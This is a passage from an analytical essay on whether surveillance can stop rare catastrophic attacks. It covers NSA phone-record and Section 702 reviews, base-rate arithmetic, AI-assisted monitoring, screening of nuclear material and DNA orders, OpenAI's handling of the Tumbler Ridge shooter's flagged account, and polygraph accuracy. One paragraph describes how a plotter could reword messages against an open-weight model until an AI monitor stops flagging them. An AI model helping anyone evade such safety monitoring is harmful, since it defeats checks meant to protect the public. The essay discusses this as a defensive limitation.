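The one suspect was Basaaly Moalin of San Diego. In 2007 the NSA found an indirect link between his phone and a number in Somalia that it was tracking. Moalin had sent money to the Somali group al-Shabaab but was not planning an attack. The FBI had investigated him before, and his number was already connected to other FBI cases, so the board thought the FBI might well have found him anyway.

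Officials also cited a 2009 plot to bomb the New York subway. The NSA uncovered it by monitoring a known suspect abroad, an al-Qaeda courier in Pakistan. Someone in the United States had sent him urgent questions about mixing explosives. The FBI identified the sender as Najibullah Zazi, put more than 100 agents from its Denver office on the case and followed him to New York. The phone records later provided one accomplice's number, but the FBI already knew about the man.

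These findings are little help in judging whether software can pick a plotter out of a whole population, because the NSA did not use the phone records that way. *Statement of David Medine* (Medine, 2014), the board chairman's testimony to Congress, describes the procedure. An analyst had to start from a number that one of 22 designated officials had reasonable grounds to connect with terrorism. The analyst could then look up that number's contacts, their contacts, and those people's contacts. If every number had 100 contacts and none overlapped, the third step would reach a million numbers. The board was testing whether storing everybody's records helps investigators who already have a suspect. It found that ordinary requests for particular records would nearly always have worked as well.

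A fair objection to counting successes is that the programme was insurance against a rare event. Even if it would foil one plot a decade on average, there would be about a 50% chance of it foiling none in seven years. But this does not explain why the records so often duplicated what the FBI had already found. Two of the board's five members disagreed with parts of its analysis.

A study by Peter Bergen and three colleagues at New America, a Washington think tank, examined how investigators first came across terrorism suspects. It covered 225 people recruited or inspired by al-Qaeda or similar groups whom US prosecutors had charged since the attacks of September 11, 2001. According to the summary quoted by Lawfare, a website on national security law, most investigations began with traditional methods such as informants, tips from local communities and targeted intelligence. According to SC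 Magazine's *Study*, NSA surveillance prompted the investigation of 7.5 per cent of the suspects, or about 17 people. Bulk phone records played a notable role in 1.8 per cent of cases, or about four.

Lawfare also published a critique that called the study "fatally flawed". One clear limitation is that the sample covers only people charged in American courts. It omits people arrested by foreign police or stopped without charges, and the NSA may contribute more to such cases. It also omits plotters who were never caught, so it can show how investigators found the people in the sample, but not what share of all plotters they found.

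### Watching chosen foreigners

PCLOB has been much more favourable about Section 702, which lets the NSA collect the calls and emails of selected foreigners abroad without individual warrants. The resulting database includes Americans' messages with those targets, and the FBI can search part of it for those messages. In 2023 a divided board concluded that the programme made the country safer, according to IAPP's *PCLOB report further divides FISA Section 702 reauthorization talks*. The board saw less value in the searches for Americans. The Brennan Center, which campaigns for tighter limits on surveillance, quotes the board's finding that the government could not name any criminal prosecution that had arisen from them.

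PCLOB's *Report on the Surveillance Program Operated Pursuant to Section 702* (2026) gives newer examples. Intelligence from the programme helped foreign police arrest people planning an attack on a high-profile concert in Europe. In 2023 the FBI stopped an American who had researched particular infrastructure sites, less than a month after first identifying him. Searches of the Section 702 data helped agents follow his plans as he switched communication platforms. Material from the programme also appeared in 63 per cent of the articles in the president's daily intelligence briefing in 2025.

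That percentage shows that officials use the data heavily, but not how many attacks it prevented. Many of the public examples came from the agencies themselves, and the report does not examine each one, as the board did in its 2014 review of the phone records. A classified version contains more. The report's independence is also in dispute. Nextgov's *Single-member surveillance watchdog backs 702 powers, raising independence questions* (2026) explains that President Trump had removed the board's three Democrats, leaving one Republican on a panel meant to have five members. The staff published the report without a full board vote, under rules an earlier board had approved. I still give the examples some weight because they fit the earlier finding that surveillance of known suspects can uncover plots, but they are weaker evidence than the 2014 review.

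Selecting people in advance helps because it raises the base rate. The programme has about 350,000 targets in a year. If 100 of them were plotters, a test with 99 per cent sensitivity and a 0.1 per cent false positive rate would flag 99 plotters and about 350 innocent people. About 22 per cent of those flagged would be plotters, compared with about 0.1 per cent when the same test is applied to 100 million adults. But the test can find only plotters who are on the list, so it would miss someone who works alone and never contacts a known suspect.

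The report's compliance figures, which are above 99 per cent for targeting, measure how often analysts followed the rules for choosing targets, not how many of the targets were dangerous. The report also shows that FBI searches for Americans fell from 57,094 in 2023 to 7,413 in 2025. Part of the fall was probably a welcome drop in unnecessary searches, but officials also blamed paperwork, tiredness with audits and fear of punishment for mistakes. If investigators are reluctant to search data that has already been collected, the system will catch a smaller share of plotters than its technology allows.

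### Predicting violence from patterns

Most of the successes above began with a suspect. To find a plotter whom nobody suspects, investigators would have to recognize him from a pattern in his behaviour. Jeff Jonas, an engineer at IBM, and Jim Harper of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argued against this approach in *Effective Counterterrorism and the Limited Role of Predictive Data Mining* (2006).

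Jonas and Harper's main point was that terrorism offers too few examples to learn from. A credit card company sees a huge number of frauds, many of them alike, and can check its predictions every day, whereas major terrorist attacks are rare and differ from one another. Mistakes also do more harm in terrorism cases, where an innocent person may get a visit from armed police rather than a phone call from a card company. Jonas and Harper preferred to follow links from people already under suspicion. They argued that this could have exposed some of the September 11 hijackers, two of whom the CIA had already connected to al-Qaeda.

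More data about each person does not make up for a shortage of cases. Suppose analysts compare 100 past attackers with the general population on 10,000 traits that have nothing to do with terrorism. If they treat a difference as meaningful when chance would produce it only 1 per cent of the time, they will find about 100 meaningless "warning signs". They would normally weed these out by testing them on new attackers, but there are hardly any, and if nobody has used a weapon before, there are no past attackers to study.

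Supporters of wide surveillance have several answers. One is to check people in stages. Suppose the 99 plotters and 100,000 innocent people from the first example go through a second test, and those it flags go through a third, each with 99 per cent sensitivity and a 1 per cent false positive rate. About 97 plotters and 10 innocent people are left, so more than nine in ten of those still under suspicion are guilty, even though no single test is perfect.

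Testing in stages is a good way to reduce false alarms, provided that the tests make different mistakes. If all three rely on the same purchases and internet searches, a chemistry teacher who looks suspicious to the first will probably look suspicious to the others. Staging also makes misses more common, because a plotter escapes if any one test clears him. Overall sensitivity falls to 97 per cent, and the chance of catching all 100 plotters falls from 37 per cent to about 5 per cent. Investigators could keep watching everyone whom the later tests cleared, but that would take the resources that staging was supposed to save.

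Richer data can help more when it shows what someone is doing instead of what kind of person he is. One video of a man assembling a bomb can be far more useful for identifying a terrorist than a thousand facts about his age, religion and shopping habits. Jonas and Harper's objection applies mainly to data about personal traits. The Panopticon would collect a lot of data about what people do, though it would invade their privacy far more.

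Surveillance might also stop plots without finding anyone, by discouraging people from starting them. Bostrom's apocalyptic residual would not fear prison, but even someone willing to die may put off an attack that he expects to fail. Zazi abandoned his plan after learning that the police were watching him, and Aum's leaders dismantled their weapons facilities in 1990 because they expected a raid. Reviews that count arrests and foiled plots miss this effect. Deterrence is unlikely to justify the phone records programme, however, because the public did not learn of it until 2013. A system that everybody knows about would deter more people, but the remaining plotters would also know what to avoid.

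### What AI changes

Intelligence agencies have long been able to collect more than their staff can read, and AI removes much of that limit. In AISI's network test this year, GPT-6.2 Astra did about 15 hours of skilled work for $168. If an AI investigation of one person's records cost the same, a government could examine everyone flagged in the first example for about $17 million, or all 100 million adults for about $17 billion. A rich country could afford the larger sum if it were frightened enough.

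Language models also weaken the objection that there are too few terrorists to train a detector on. A model trained on ordinary text can recognize a question about mixing explosives without having been trained on thousands of terrorists' emails. The NSA noticed Zazi's questions because he sent them to a man it was already watching. Software that scanned everyone's email might have flagged them even if he had written to someone the NSA wasn't watching. That would be an improvement on searching phone records, at least for finding plotters careless enough to write such things where a government can read them.

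AI may also make a cover story harder to keep up. The essay *The Erosion of Secrecy Under AI-Enhanced Surveillance* argues that people leave traces in many places, such as phones and doorbell cameras, and that these traces have to agree. As AI gets better at comparing them, a liar must fake more and more evidence that fits together. The argument is plausible for someone who has to explain a year of unusual purchases. It is less convincing for a plotter whose life is ordinary apart from one fact, since he has little to fake and only needs to keep quiet. The essay gives no measurements of how often such a system would catch anyone. It also assumes that no single body controls the sensors and the analysis, which would not be true of a state-run Panopticon.

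Making messages cheaper to read also doesn't necessarily make intent easier to predict. Imagine an AI that reads every message in the country and never misunderstands one. It finds 50,000 people who have seriously written that they want to kill many others, including 80 of the 100 plotters. Only one in 625 of the people it has found is a plotter, and it has missed the 20 plotters who wrote no such message. I made up these numbers, but any real ones would raise the same difficulty, because many people express violent wishes they never act on and some attackers don't announce theirs. The AI could then look for differences between the 80 and the rest, but it would again have very few cases to learn from.

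AI could also make failures more correlated, because copies of the same model are likely to miss the same things, whereas human analysts vary in what they overlook. A plotter with access to a similar open-weight model could revise his messages until the model no longer flagged them, then pass the wording on to others. Using several models would help, though models trained on similar data may still make similar mistakes.

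Surveillance is more likely to work when the system only has to recognize preparations. Bostrom says that whether a plot can feasibly be intercepted depends on how long the preparations take, how visible they are, and whether anyone can tell them apart from activities a government does not want to forbid. AI that watches video could do well when preparations are slow, visible and distinctive. In the easy nukes world, it might learn to recognize the forbidden arrangement of glass, metal and battery without knowing anything about the person holding it. But a biologist making a dangerous pathogen may go through much the same motions as a colleague making a vaccine, so a record of the DNA they had ordered might reveal more than video.

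## Monitoring materials, laboratories and AI services

Investigators can see from a record of DNA orders what somebody is trying to obtain, without knowing anything else about them. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano gave this approach its slogan in the title of a blog post, *Surveil things, not people* (2018). He thought technology might advance until one person's share of humanity's resources was enough to destroy the world easily, and that society would have to change a great deal to cope.

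The case for monitoring materials, laboratories and AI services rests on base rates. If a weapon needs an input that few people buy, anyone who builds the weapon has to join that small group. Suppose that in the country with 100 million adults and 100 plotters, all the plotters need something that only 20,000 people buy. Investigators could then test only the buyers and leave the other 99.98 million adults alone. A test with 99 per cent sensitivity and a 0.1 per cent false positive rate would flag 99 plotters and about 20 innocent people. About 83 per cent of the alarms would be right, compared with one in 1,000 when the same test covers everybody. If there were only one plotter among the buyers, about one alarm in 21 would be right, but investigators could easily check 21 people by hand.

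Monitoring materials has the further advantage of avoiding a weakness of Section 702, under which analysts must pick their targets and so miss a loner who never contacts a suspect, because a loner who needs plutonium still has to buy or steal it from somebody.

The argument fails when the inputs are ordinary objects, as in Bostrom's "easy nukes" case, because a government that tries to control very common things ends up watching people anyway. It could ban glass and seize batteries, but pieces of glass would lie around for a long time and some people would hide their batteries. Bostrom expects enforcement to involve informants, frequent police raids on homes and continuous digital monitoring.

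Most real inputs fall somewhere in between, and a scarce one can become common. One way to slow this would be to control each new technology from the start, along with everything people make with it, and leave older technology unrestricted. An attacker would then have to redevelop the new technology without help. But the controllers would need to understand what every device could do, and they would have a lot of power over everyone who used one.

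### Nuclear material

Plutonium and highly enriched uranium suit this method best because they are scarce and hardly anyone has a private use for them. *7. DEFEND AGAINST PHYSICAL THREATS*, a book chapter from the technology non-profit Foresight Institute, points out that monitoring them is therefore not very intrusive.

The people who see the records are plant operators, national regulators and, in many countries, inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Operators do the accounting much as a shop does its stocktaking:

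material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

The difference between the recorded and measured amounts of material is almost never exactly zero, because some material sticks to pipes and every measurement is slightly off. Operators investigate when the difference is larger than these causes can plausibly explain.

Stocktaking detects theft less reliably at larger plants. The IAEA treats 8 kilograms of plutonium as roughly the amount that might be enough for a bomb. Suppose a plant handles 800 kilograms between stocktakings and its measurement errors have a standard deviation of 0.3 per cent, or 2.4 kilograms. If the operator investigates whenever more than 4 kilograms seem to be missing, about 5 per cent of honest stocktakings will raise a false alarm, and the operator will notice a theft of 8 kilograms about 95 per cent of the time. At a plant ten times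 as large, the errors would also be ten times as large, and with the same rate of false alarms the operator would notice the same theft only about 9 per cent of the time. Large plants therefore need more frequent stocktaking, as well as guards, seals, cameras and radiation detectors at the exits.

Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, countries without nuclear weapons must account to the IAEA for all their nuclear material. The nuclear-armed states account for their military stocks themselves, outside this system. Accounting can miss a slow theft by an insider, material that nobody measured properly, and a government that deliberately hands material over.

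According to Bostrom, no non-state actor is believed ever to have possessed a nuclear weapon. It is hard to say how much of this is due to accounting for nuclear material, since stealing the material, building a bomb and delivering it would all be difficult.

### DNA orders

Biology is harder to monitor because the relevant processes happen at the scale of molecules, often in small laboratories with general-purpose equipment. The Foresight Institute chapter concludes that monitoring them closely enough might mean giving up privacy in the home.

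DNA synthesis offers one convenient checkpoint. Many biologists don't make long pieces of DNA themselves, but send the sequence to a company that makes the molecule for them. The company's software can compare each order with a list of "sequences of concern", such as genes that make a pathogen more harmful, and its staff can check that the customer is a real researcher with a reason to want it. If these checks raise doubts, the company can refuse the order and report it.

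The US government has so far relied mainly on its power as a funder. The health department's *Screening Framework Guidance for Providers and Users of Synthetic Nucleic Acids* (2023) set out recommended practice. In April 2024 the White House science office made screening a condition of federal research money, as ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* explains. Scientists with federal life-science grants were to buy synthetic nucleic acids only from suppliers that followed the rules. According to the forum post *White House publishes framework for Nucleic Acid Screening*, those suppliers had to attest that they screened customers and sequences, reported suspicious orders to the FBI and kept records.

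In May 2025 a presidential order directed agencies to revise or replace this framework. The replacement still applies to federally funded science. In *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological dangers, calls on Congress to cover other buyers. The policy leaves out the people who most need watching, because a rogue actor is unlikely to apply for a federal grant. It still helps indirectly, because companies that want to sell to universities have to screen and may find it simplest to screen everybody.

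A bill now before Congress, introduced by Senator Tom Cotton in January 2026, would close the gap. It would direct the commerce secretary to make gene synthesis companies screen their orders and customers, according to National Law Review's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework* (2026). In June, scientists, security experts and former White House officials called for mandatory screening in an open letter, GEN's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026).

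American law would not bind a company that operates entirely abroad. Britain, the European Union and New Zealand have their own initiatives, and Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, argues that the United States could spread screening further without a treaty, because many foreign companies would probably screen if they had to do so to sell to American customers. That seems plausible for large exporters, but a careful plotter would go to a small company with no American customers, and the requirement would do little about those.

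Even perfect screening of DNA orders would miss some attacks. Neither Aum Shinrikyo's anthrax nor the Ohio man's ricin required synthetic DNA. Screeners can also miss a dangerous sequence that nobody has listed yet. Screening matters most for engineered or rebuilt pathogens, which also come closest to Bostrom's "bio-doom".

### Conversations with AI models

Companies that run AI models on their own computers can examine what their customers ask for. After a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, OpenAI's vice president of global policy wrote to Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, to describe the company's procedure (O'Leary, 2026). Automated systems scan people's use of ChatGPT for signs of serious violence. Human reviewers then decide whether the user has broken the rules and whether to tell the police.

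In June 2025 OpenAI's system flagged an account belonging to Jesse Van Rootselaar. The conversations involved scenarios of gun violence, according to The Tyee (2026), a Canadian news site. About a dozen employees debated what to do, and some urged managers to warn the authorities, according to a Wall Street Journal report relayed in UNN's *New details emerge in the Tumbler Ridge mass murder case*. OpenAI banned the account but did not contact the police. In February 2026 Van Rootselaar, who was 18, killed eight people and wounded many others before committing suicide.

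At the time of the ban, OpenAI referred a user to the police only if it saw "an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others". The company said it tried not to refer too many people because unannounced police visits can be distressing and referrals raise privacy concerns, according to CityNews' *Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT account banned in 2025 for references to violence* (2026).

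The automated system flagged the attacker more than six months in advance. The failure came later, when people had to decide what the alarm meant, much as in Kameido. CityNews reported that Roblox, a gaming platform, had also banned Van Rootselaar's account, over a simulated shooting spree. The attacker had also written elsewhere online about psychotic breaks and an interest in mass shooters. A police officer who had seen all of this together might have judged the risk differently from a reviewer who saw only the chats.

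The ban didn't stop Van Rootselaar from using ChatGPT, either. After the police released the attacker's name, OpenAI found a second account, which its system for catching repeat offenders had missed. A company that bans a dangerous user without telling anyone may lose track of that person.

### What OpenAI changed

O'Leary wrote in her letter that the company had loosened its criteria some months earlier. Reviewers now consider that a user may be planning violence without mentioning a target, a method or a date, and mental health and behaviour experts help with difficult cases. Under the new criteria, OpenAI would have referred the June 2025 account. She didn't say exactly when the change took effect, and OpenAI did not answer when Global News asked.

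O'Leary also promised a direct contact for Canadian police, better detection of banned users who return, and periodic checks of the automated system's thresholds. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, then offered to report threats straight to the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP). Solomon said that OpenAI would also apply the new standard to accounts it had flagged earlier. *OpenAI sets new safety standards following Solomon meeting* reports that the company did not specifically confirm this to BetaKit.

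The dispute continues. A journalist has since published some of the attacker's conversations, and the Canadian government said they raised "serious questions" about OpenAI, as Vennavally-Rao reported in *Ottawa says Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT report raises ‘serious questions’ about OpenAI* (2026). In October OpenAI challenged an order from British Columbia's privacy commissioner to produce documents about the shooting, according to The Canadian Press' *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026).

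One terrible case can't show that the old threshold was too high, because it leaves out the users who wrote similar things and never hurt anyone. O'Leary's letter gives no figures for them. Suppose that reviewers see 10,000 equally alarming accounts a year and that 10 of the users later attack somebody. If the company reported them all, it would give the police the names of 9,990 people who were never going to attack anyone.

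Whether this would be worth it depends largely on what the police do with each report. They could quietly check whether the person owns guns or has worried other people, which a company usually can't do. That would do little harm to most of the 9,990, although they would still be in a police file. If the police sent armed officers to somebody's door after every report, the old threshold would look much more reasonable.

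The case also shows that monitoring AI use is often more like monitoring people than monitoring materials. A person can carry out a shooting without a chatbot, so the chats were only evidence of a state of mind, and reviewers had the usual difficulty of telling the few dangerous people from the many who only write about violence. AI use is more like a material when the AI's help is itself the scarce input, for example if a novice could not make a pathogen without expert advice from a leading model. The company could then refuse the help whatever the customer's intentions, much as a DNA supplier can refuse an order, and investigate afterwards.

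### Machines and models outside anyone's view

Companies can monitor only the orders and requests they handle. A benchtop synthesizer makes DNA in the buyer's own laboratory, so no supplier sees the order. When people run an open-weight AI model on their own computers, no provider sees their requests either. As both technologies improve, fewer dangerous activities may need a monitored service.

The problem with synthesizers looks manageable for now, because the machines themselves can be monitored. According to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, the 2024 framework called for manufacturers to build screening into the device, so that it checks each sequence before making it. Bostrom's idea of leaving synthesis to a few monitored companies would go further. The government may need new powers for either approach. In its advice to the White House, ARI (2025), an advocacy group, called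 for Congress to provide clearer authority to regulate benchtop machines and buyers who receive no federal funding.

A commenter on Leong's forum post *Is some kind of minimally-invasive mass surveillance required for catastrophic risk prevention?* (2020) noted that US gun dealers must keep sales records for at least 20 years, and suggested similar records for biotechnology equipment. Leong replied that limited systems work decently for guns but would probably fail once one person could kill thousands or millions.

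He is right that controls on a much deadlier weapon must fail far less often. But the comparison with guns may be too pessimistic, because guns are common, last for decades and change hands privately. There are far fewer DNA synthesizers, and a manufacturer that supplies their chemicals or software updates can stay in touch with the owners. This advantage will shrink if the machines become cheap or people learn to build their own.

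Open-weight models are a harder problem. The same commenter doubted that governments could control cyber weapons by monitoring computers, since nearly all computer users are innocent and skilled ones could remove the monitoring software. A developer also can't recall a model after people have copied it. Governments could monitor the expensive chips that the largest models need, or ask companies that rent out these chips to identify their customers, but this would help only while capable models need such hardware.

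Monitoring the leading models still gives defenders some time, because until open-weight models catch up, a rogue actor who wants the best help has to ask a company that may be watching. Defenders can use that time to fix software or prepare in other ways, but if they don't, monitoring only postpones the danger.

### Companies as investigators

Monitoring of this kind turns private employees into something like detectives, without a detective's training, powers or accountability. OpenAI set the threshold for calling the police, applied it and later changed it. Neither its customers nor the people of Tumbler Ridge had a say in these decisions. A company may also report too little to avoid losing customers, or too much to avoid blame after a disaster.

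Legislators could reduce the problem by writing the threshold into law and requiring companies to keep records that an outside body can inspect. Banks must already report suspicious transactions. Financial firms in the United States send the government millions of reports a year, partly because they face penalties for missing a criminal but seldom for reporting an innocent customer. An AI company under a similar duty might send the police more chats from innocent users, such as novelists and angry teenagers, than they could review.

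Specialist companies also know things that officials don't, such as how to interpret DNA sequences or how people try to trick AI models, so it makes sense for them to do the first sorting. The case for letting them make the final decision is much weaker. Even when the government writes the rules, the industry may influence them too much, and Hopkins lists this regulatory capture among the risks for DNA screening.

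### Researchers who set off the alarm

Most people who order DNA from a dangerous pathogen are probably working on vaccines, tests or treatments, and a screening system will flag them repeatedly. Suppose suppliers receive a million orders a year, 10 of them from plotters, and the software flags 9 of those 10 along with 0.5 per cent of the innocent orders. It will then raise about 5,000 false alarms, or more than 500 for every plotter it flags.

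These numbers look almost as bad as those for mass surveillance, but a false alarm here does much less harm. A supplier can email the customer and ask which institution they work for and who approved the project. If this clears 98 per cent of the innocent customers and one plotter with a good cover story, 8 plotters and about 100 innocent people remain. The other researchers lose a few days, and suppliers could spare many of them this delay by approving established laboratories in advance.

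Advance approval has a weakness, because the plotter might work in one of the approved laboratories. The FBI concluded that Bruce Ivins, an anthrax researcher at a US Army laboratory, had sent the letters that killed five people in 2001, although he died before any trial. His job gave him a legitimate reason to handle the bacterium, so a check on customers would have cleared him. Bostrom's background checks on laboratory staff, together with monitoring at work, would help. That means watching people, but only a small number, who chose the job and could know about the monitoring before they took it.

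## How accurate lie detection is

Nobody has found a bodily or verbal sign that appears only when people lie. Examiners infer lying from other things, such as fear, mental effort, recognition or a lack of detail. Fear can mislead them, because an honest person may be terrified of a false accusation and a practised liar may be calm. An employer who feared that one scientist in an approved laboratory was planning an attack therefore could not rely on questioning everybody who worked there to find that person.

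Without any special method, people correctly tell a stranger's lies from truths about 54 per cent of the time, only slightly better than a coin toss. *Prospects of functional magnetic resonance imaging as lie detector*, a review article, takes this figure from the psychologists Charles Bond and Bella DePaulo, whose meta-analysis, a statistical pooling of earlier research, covered 206 documents. Police officers, magistrates and psychiatrists do no better. *Artificial Intelligence can Recognize Whether a Job Applicant is Selling and/or Lying* (Suen, Hung and colleagues, 2026) reports that people recognized 61 per cent of truthful messages but only 47 per cent of lies. If half the messages were lies, people believed 57 per cent of them overall, so part of the problem is that people tend to believe what they are told.

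### What a polygraph examiner does

A polygraph records breathing, sweating, heart rate and blood pressure while a person answers questions. The questions largely determine what an examiner can learn from these signals. In CREST's *The Polygraph*, a podcast debate from a British centre for research on security threats, the psychologist Aldert Vrij describes the two main kinds of test. Suppose a vial of dangerous bacteria has disappeared from a laboratory and the police suspect a technician.

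The comparison question test, which examiners use widely, has three steps:

1. The examiner asks a relevant question, such as "Did you take the vial?" This may alarm an innocent technician as much as a guilty one.
2. The examiner also asks a comparison question about a vaguer offence, such as "Have you ever taken anything that wasn't yours?" Nearly everyone has, but the examiner leads the technician to believe that admitting it would make him look guilty, so he says no.
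3. The examiner compares the two reactions. An innocent technician should react more strongly to the comparison question, because that is the one he is lying about. A guilty technician is lying about both, but should worry more about the vial.

The assumption about innocent people is the weak point. An innocent technician who expects to lose his job and perhaps go to prison over the vial may care much more about that accusation than about a pen he stole years ago.

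The concealed information test avoids this problem because the examiner looks for recognition. Suppose the police have told nobody which freezer the thief opened. The examiner names six freezers and checks whether the technician reacts most strongly to the right one. If all the options look equally plausible to an innocent technician, he has a 1 in 6 chance of doing so by luck. The chance that he does so on every question falls to 1 in 36 with two such questions and 1 in 7,776 with five.

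Recognition doesn't reliably indicate guilt or lying. A colleague who discovered the theft would also recognize the freezer, and a thief in a hurry might not remember it. The bigger limitation is that the examiner needs several details that only a guilty person would know. If nothing has happened yet, or if newspapers have printed all the details, the examiner has little to ask about.

### What the accuracy figures mean

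Both sides in the polygraph debate cite the US National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003). Its committee found 57 studies good enough to use, all of which tested people about specific incidents. In most of the laboratory studies, researchers told some volunteers to commit a mock crime and deny it. The researchers knew who was lying, but the volunteers, often students or military trainees, had little to lose. Seven field studies used police or examiners' files on real suspects and relied on confessions or other strong evidence to establish the truth.

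The National Research Council measured polygraph accuracy with an index that runs from 0.5 for guessing to 1 for a perfect test. The index is the chance that a randomly chosen liar's chart looks more deceptive than a randomly chosen honest person's. The median was 0.86 for 52 sets of laboratory results, covering 3,099 examinations, and 0.89 for seven field studies.

If the scores of liars and honest people form bell curves of equal width, an index of 0.86 means that the centres of the curves are about 1.5 standard deviations apart. With equal numbers of liars and honest people, examiners would then be right about 78 per cent of the time, not 86 per cent. A separation of 1.5 is far below the 5.4 needed in the earlier example of picking plotters out of a whole population.

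Results also varied widely between studies. Where the false positive rate was about 10 per cent, sensitivity ranged from 43 to 100 per cent. More recent studies did not show better accuracy than older ones.

The committee thought that even these figures overstated accuracy in ordinary use. The field studies have a particularly misleading bias, because guilty suspects who fail the test are more likely to be confirmed as guilty than those who pass. Suppose that examiners test 100 guilty suspects and 70 fail. The police press those 70 and get confessions from 50. They lose interest in the 30 who passed, and only two of these are exposed. A researcher who later studies the confirmed cases will find 52 guilty people, 50 of whom failed the test, and will calculate a sensitivity of 96 per cent when the real figure was 70 per cent.

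Vrij calls the concealed information test one of the best lie detection methods ever invented. Its median index was higher than that of the comparison question test, 0.88 against 0.85, but the difference was not statistically significant. Its main advantage is that its logic is clearer and an examiner can calculate how likely an innocent person is to fail.

The committee concluded that specific-incident tests detect lying at rates "well above chance, though well below perfection" in people who aren't trained in countermeasures. It feared that countermeasures would most help the people who pose the greatest threat.

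### Looking for ten spies

Screening is a different task. The examiner has no particular incident to ask about and wants to know whether anyone in a group has done something wrong. The National Research Council illustrated the problem with 10,000 government employees, 10 of whom are spies. It assumed an accuracy index of 0.90, which is better than it expected of real polygraph screening, and compared two thresholds for failing the test:

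| | Threshold set to catch most spies | Threshold set to limit false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Spies who fail | 8 | 2 |
| Loyal employees who fail | 1,598 | 39 |
| Spies who pass | 2 | 8 |
| Loyal employees who pass | 8,392 | 9,951 |
| Share of those failing who are spies | 0.5% | 4.9% |

At the first threshold, investigators would have to clear about 200 loyal employees for every spy they found. At the second, they would have only 41 people to investigate, but the test would miss eight of the ten spies. It would still classify more than 99.5 per cent of employees correctly, though passing everyone without a test would classify 99.9 per cent correctly.

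An employer learns almost nothing when an employee passes the second version of the test. About one in 1,245 of those who pass is a spy, compared with one in 1,000 of all employees. Doctors deal with unreliable screening by giving people who test positive a better test, but polygraph examiners don't have one. The committee therefore advised agencies that insist on screening to treat a failed test only as a reason to investigate further.

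Real screening is probably less accurate than assumed in the table, because its questions can be more ambiguous than "Did you take the vial?" When asked "Have you ever revealed classified information to an unauthorized person?", a conscientious employee can worry about a careless remark at dinner, while a spy can decide that his contact doesn't count as unauthorized.

There is very little direct evidence. A National Research Council committee found only one study of real screening that reported results, covering 769 tests of applicants for security jobs at Atlanta's airport. Its accuracy index was 0.81, but the examiners had scored the charts by impression and the study fell below the committee's minimum standards. A Defense Department study with staged offences had an index of 0.90. However, when honest participants failed the test, the examiners looked for an innocent explanation and sometimes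 removed them from the results, which they did not do when liars failed.

In several studies, examiners could tell that someone was lying but not which answer was the lie. This could seriously mislead an investigator. If a spy reacts to a question about foreign contacts and then admits to an undeclared holiday romance, the examiner may think the romance explains the reaction and stop questioning him.

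### A dispute over usefulness

Vrij's opponent in the debate is Don Grubin, a forensic psychiatrist who helped introduce polygraph tests for sex offenders in Britain. Grubin says the polygraph is not really a lie detector, and that people overlook the information offenders disclose during the test. In one comparison, offenders who took the tests made roughly five times as many new disclosures that helped officials manage them as offenders who did not. Those who took the tests were volunteers, and critics expected compulsory tests to produce fewer disclosures. The government then ran a trial of compulsory tests, which the University of Kent evaluated favourably, and introduced the tests nationally in 2014.

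Vrij accepts that offenders disclose more when they take a polygraph test. But the test usually comes after other interviews, and he thinks whichever interview came last would turn up something new. A good interviewer without a polygraph might learn just as much. An offender who fails may confess to something minor to satisfy the examiner, and one who takes the test every few months learns which subjects come up. Vrij also says the tests have had no effect on reoffending, which he considers the most important outcome.

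Grubin and Vrij also disagree about the 2003 review. Grubin says it found that single-issue tests were 80 to 90 per cent accurate, but the committee reported an index mostly between 0.81 and 0.91 and warned readers not to treat it as a percentage of correct answers. If liars' and truth-tellers' scores form bell curves of equal width and half the people are lying, that range corresponds to about 73 to 83 per cent correct. Vrij complains that practitioners quote figures from specific-incident tests when selling much vaguer ones. Grubin replies that many criticisms of the polygraph are criticisms of bad practice, which training and supervision can correct. He does not want courts to use the results as evidence.

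Much of this dispute arises because people judge the polygraph by different standards. A test can produce admissions without being accurate, as long as people believe in it. But Grubin also says that a passed test reassured managers that they weren't missing anything obvious, and for that purpose accuracy is essential.

Offenders are a more promising group to screen than government employees, because more of them have something to hide. Suppose half do, and the test works as well as in the first column of the table, with 80 per cent sensitivity and a 16 per cent false positive rate. About 83 per cent of those who fail will be hiding something, so a failed test would be useful to a probation officer. But 19 per cent of those who pass will also be hiding something. These assumptions support both Grubin's view that a failed test is worth following up and Vrij's view that a pass can give false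 reassurance.

### Intentions, faces and voices

To prevent an attack, officials need to know what people intend to do, and the evidence that lie detection can reveal this is weaker still. JASON, a group of scientists that advises the US government, studied the question for the Defense Department in *Quest for Truth* (Keller-McNulty, Breaker and colleagues, 2008). The group agreed with the earlier committee that polygraph tests about a specific incident do better than chance and that screening tests are not useful. It found no scientific evidence that anyone could detect intent or predict future behaviour, and added that cultural differences make deception harder to detect. The department released the report only in February 2021, after a decade-long appeal.

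The JASON scientists were also sceptical about success stories from airports. Officers in one US programme picked out passengers whose behaviour looked suspicious, and media reports said that 1 or 2 per cent of them were arrested. The charges involved drugs, weapons or outstanding warrants, not terrorism. The scientists asked whether police would have made just as many arrests by stopping people at random in an American city, since without that comparison nobody could tell whether the officers had any skill.

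The panel reviewed devices that measure people from a distance, including lasers that detect a heartbeat, cameras that record skin temperature and equipment that tracks the eyes. Aftergood (2021), in an article also called *Quest for Truth*, explains that the panel found most of these devices unproven as lie detectors and none mature. The panel was harsher about voice stress analysis, in which software searches a recording for signs of strain. The scientists wrote that a cardboard box covered in foil would be cheaper and could also persuade people that a lie detector was present.

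Thermal imaging seemed more accurate at detecting lies in its first published results than another analysis suggested. In 2001 researchers filmed the faces of 30 army trainees with a thermal camera after a mock crime. In a paper in *Nature*, some of them reported that the camera had correctly cleared 11 of 12 honest people, while the polygraph had cleared eight. The National Research Council pointed out that the paper covered only some of the participants and did not explain how the researchers had chosen them. In the Defense Department's own analysis, the camera alone had an accuracy index of 0.70, compared with 0.88 for the polygraph.

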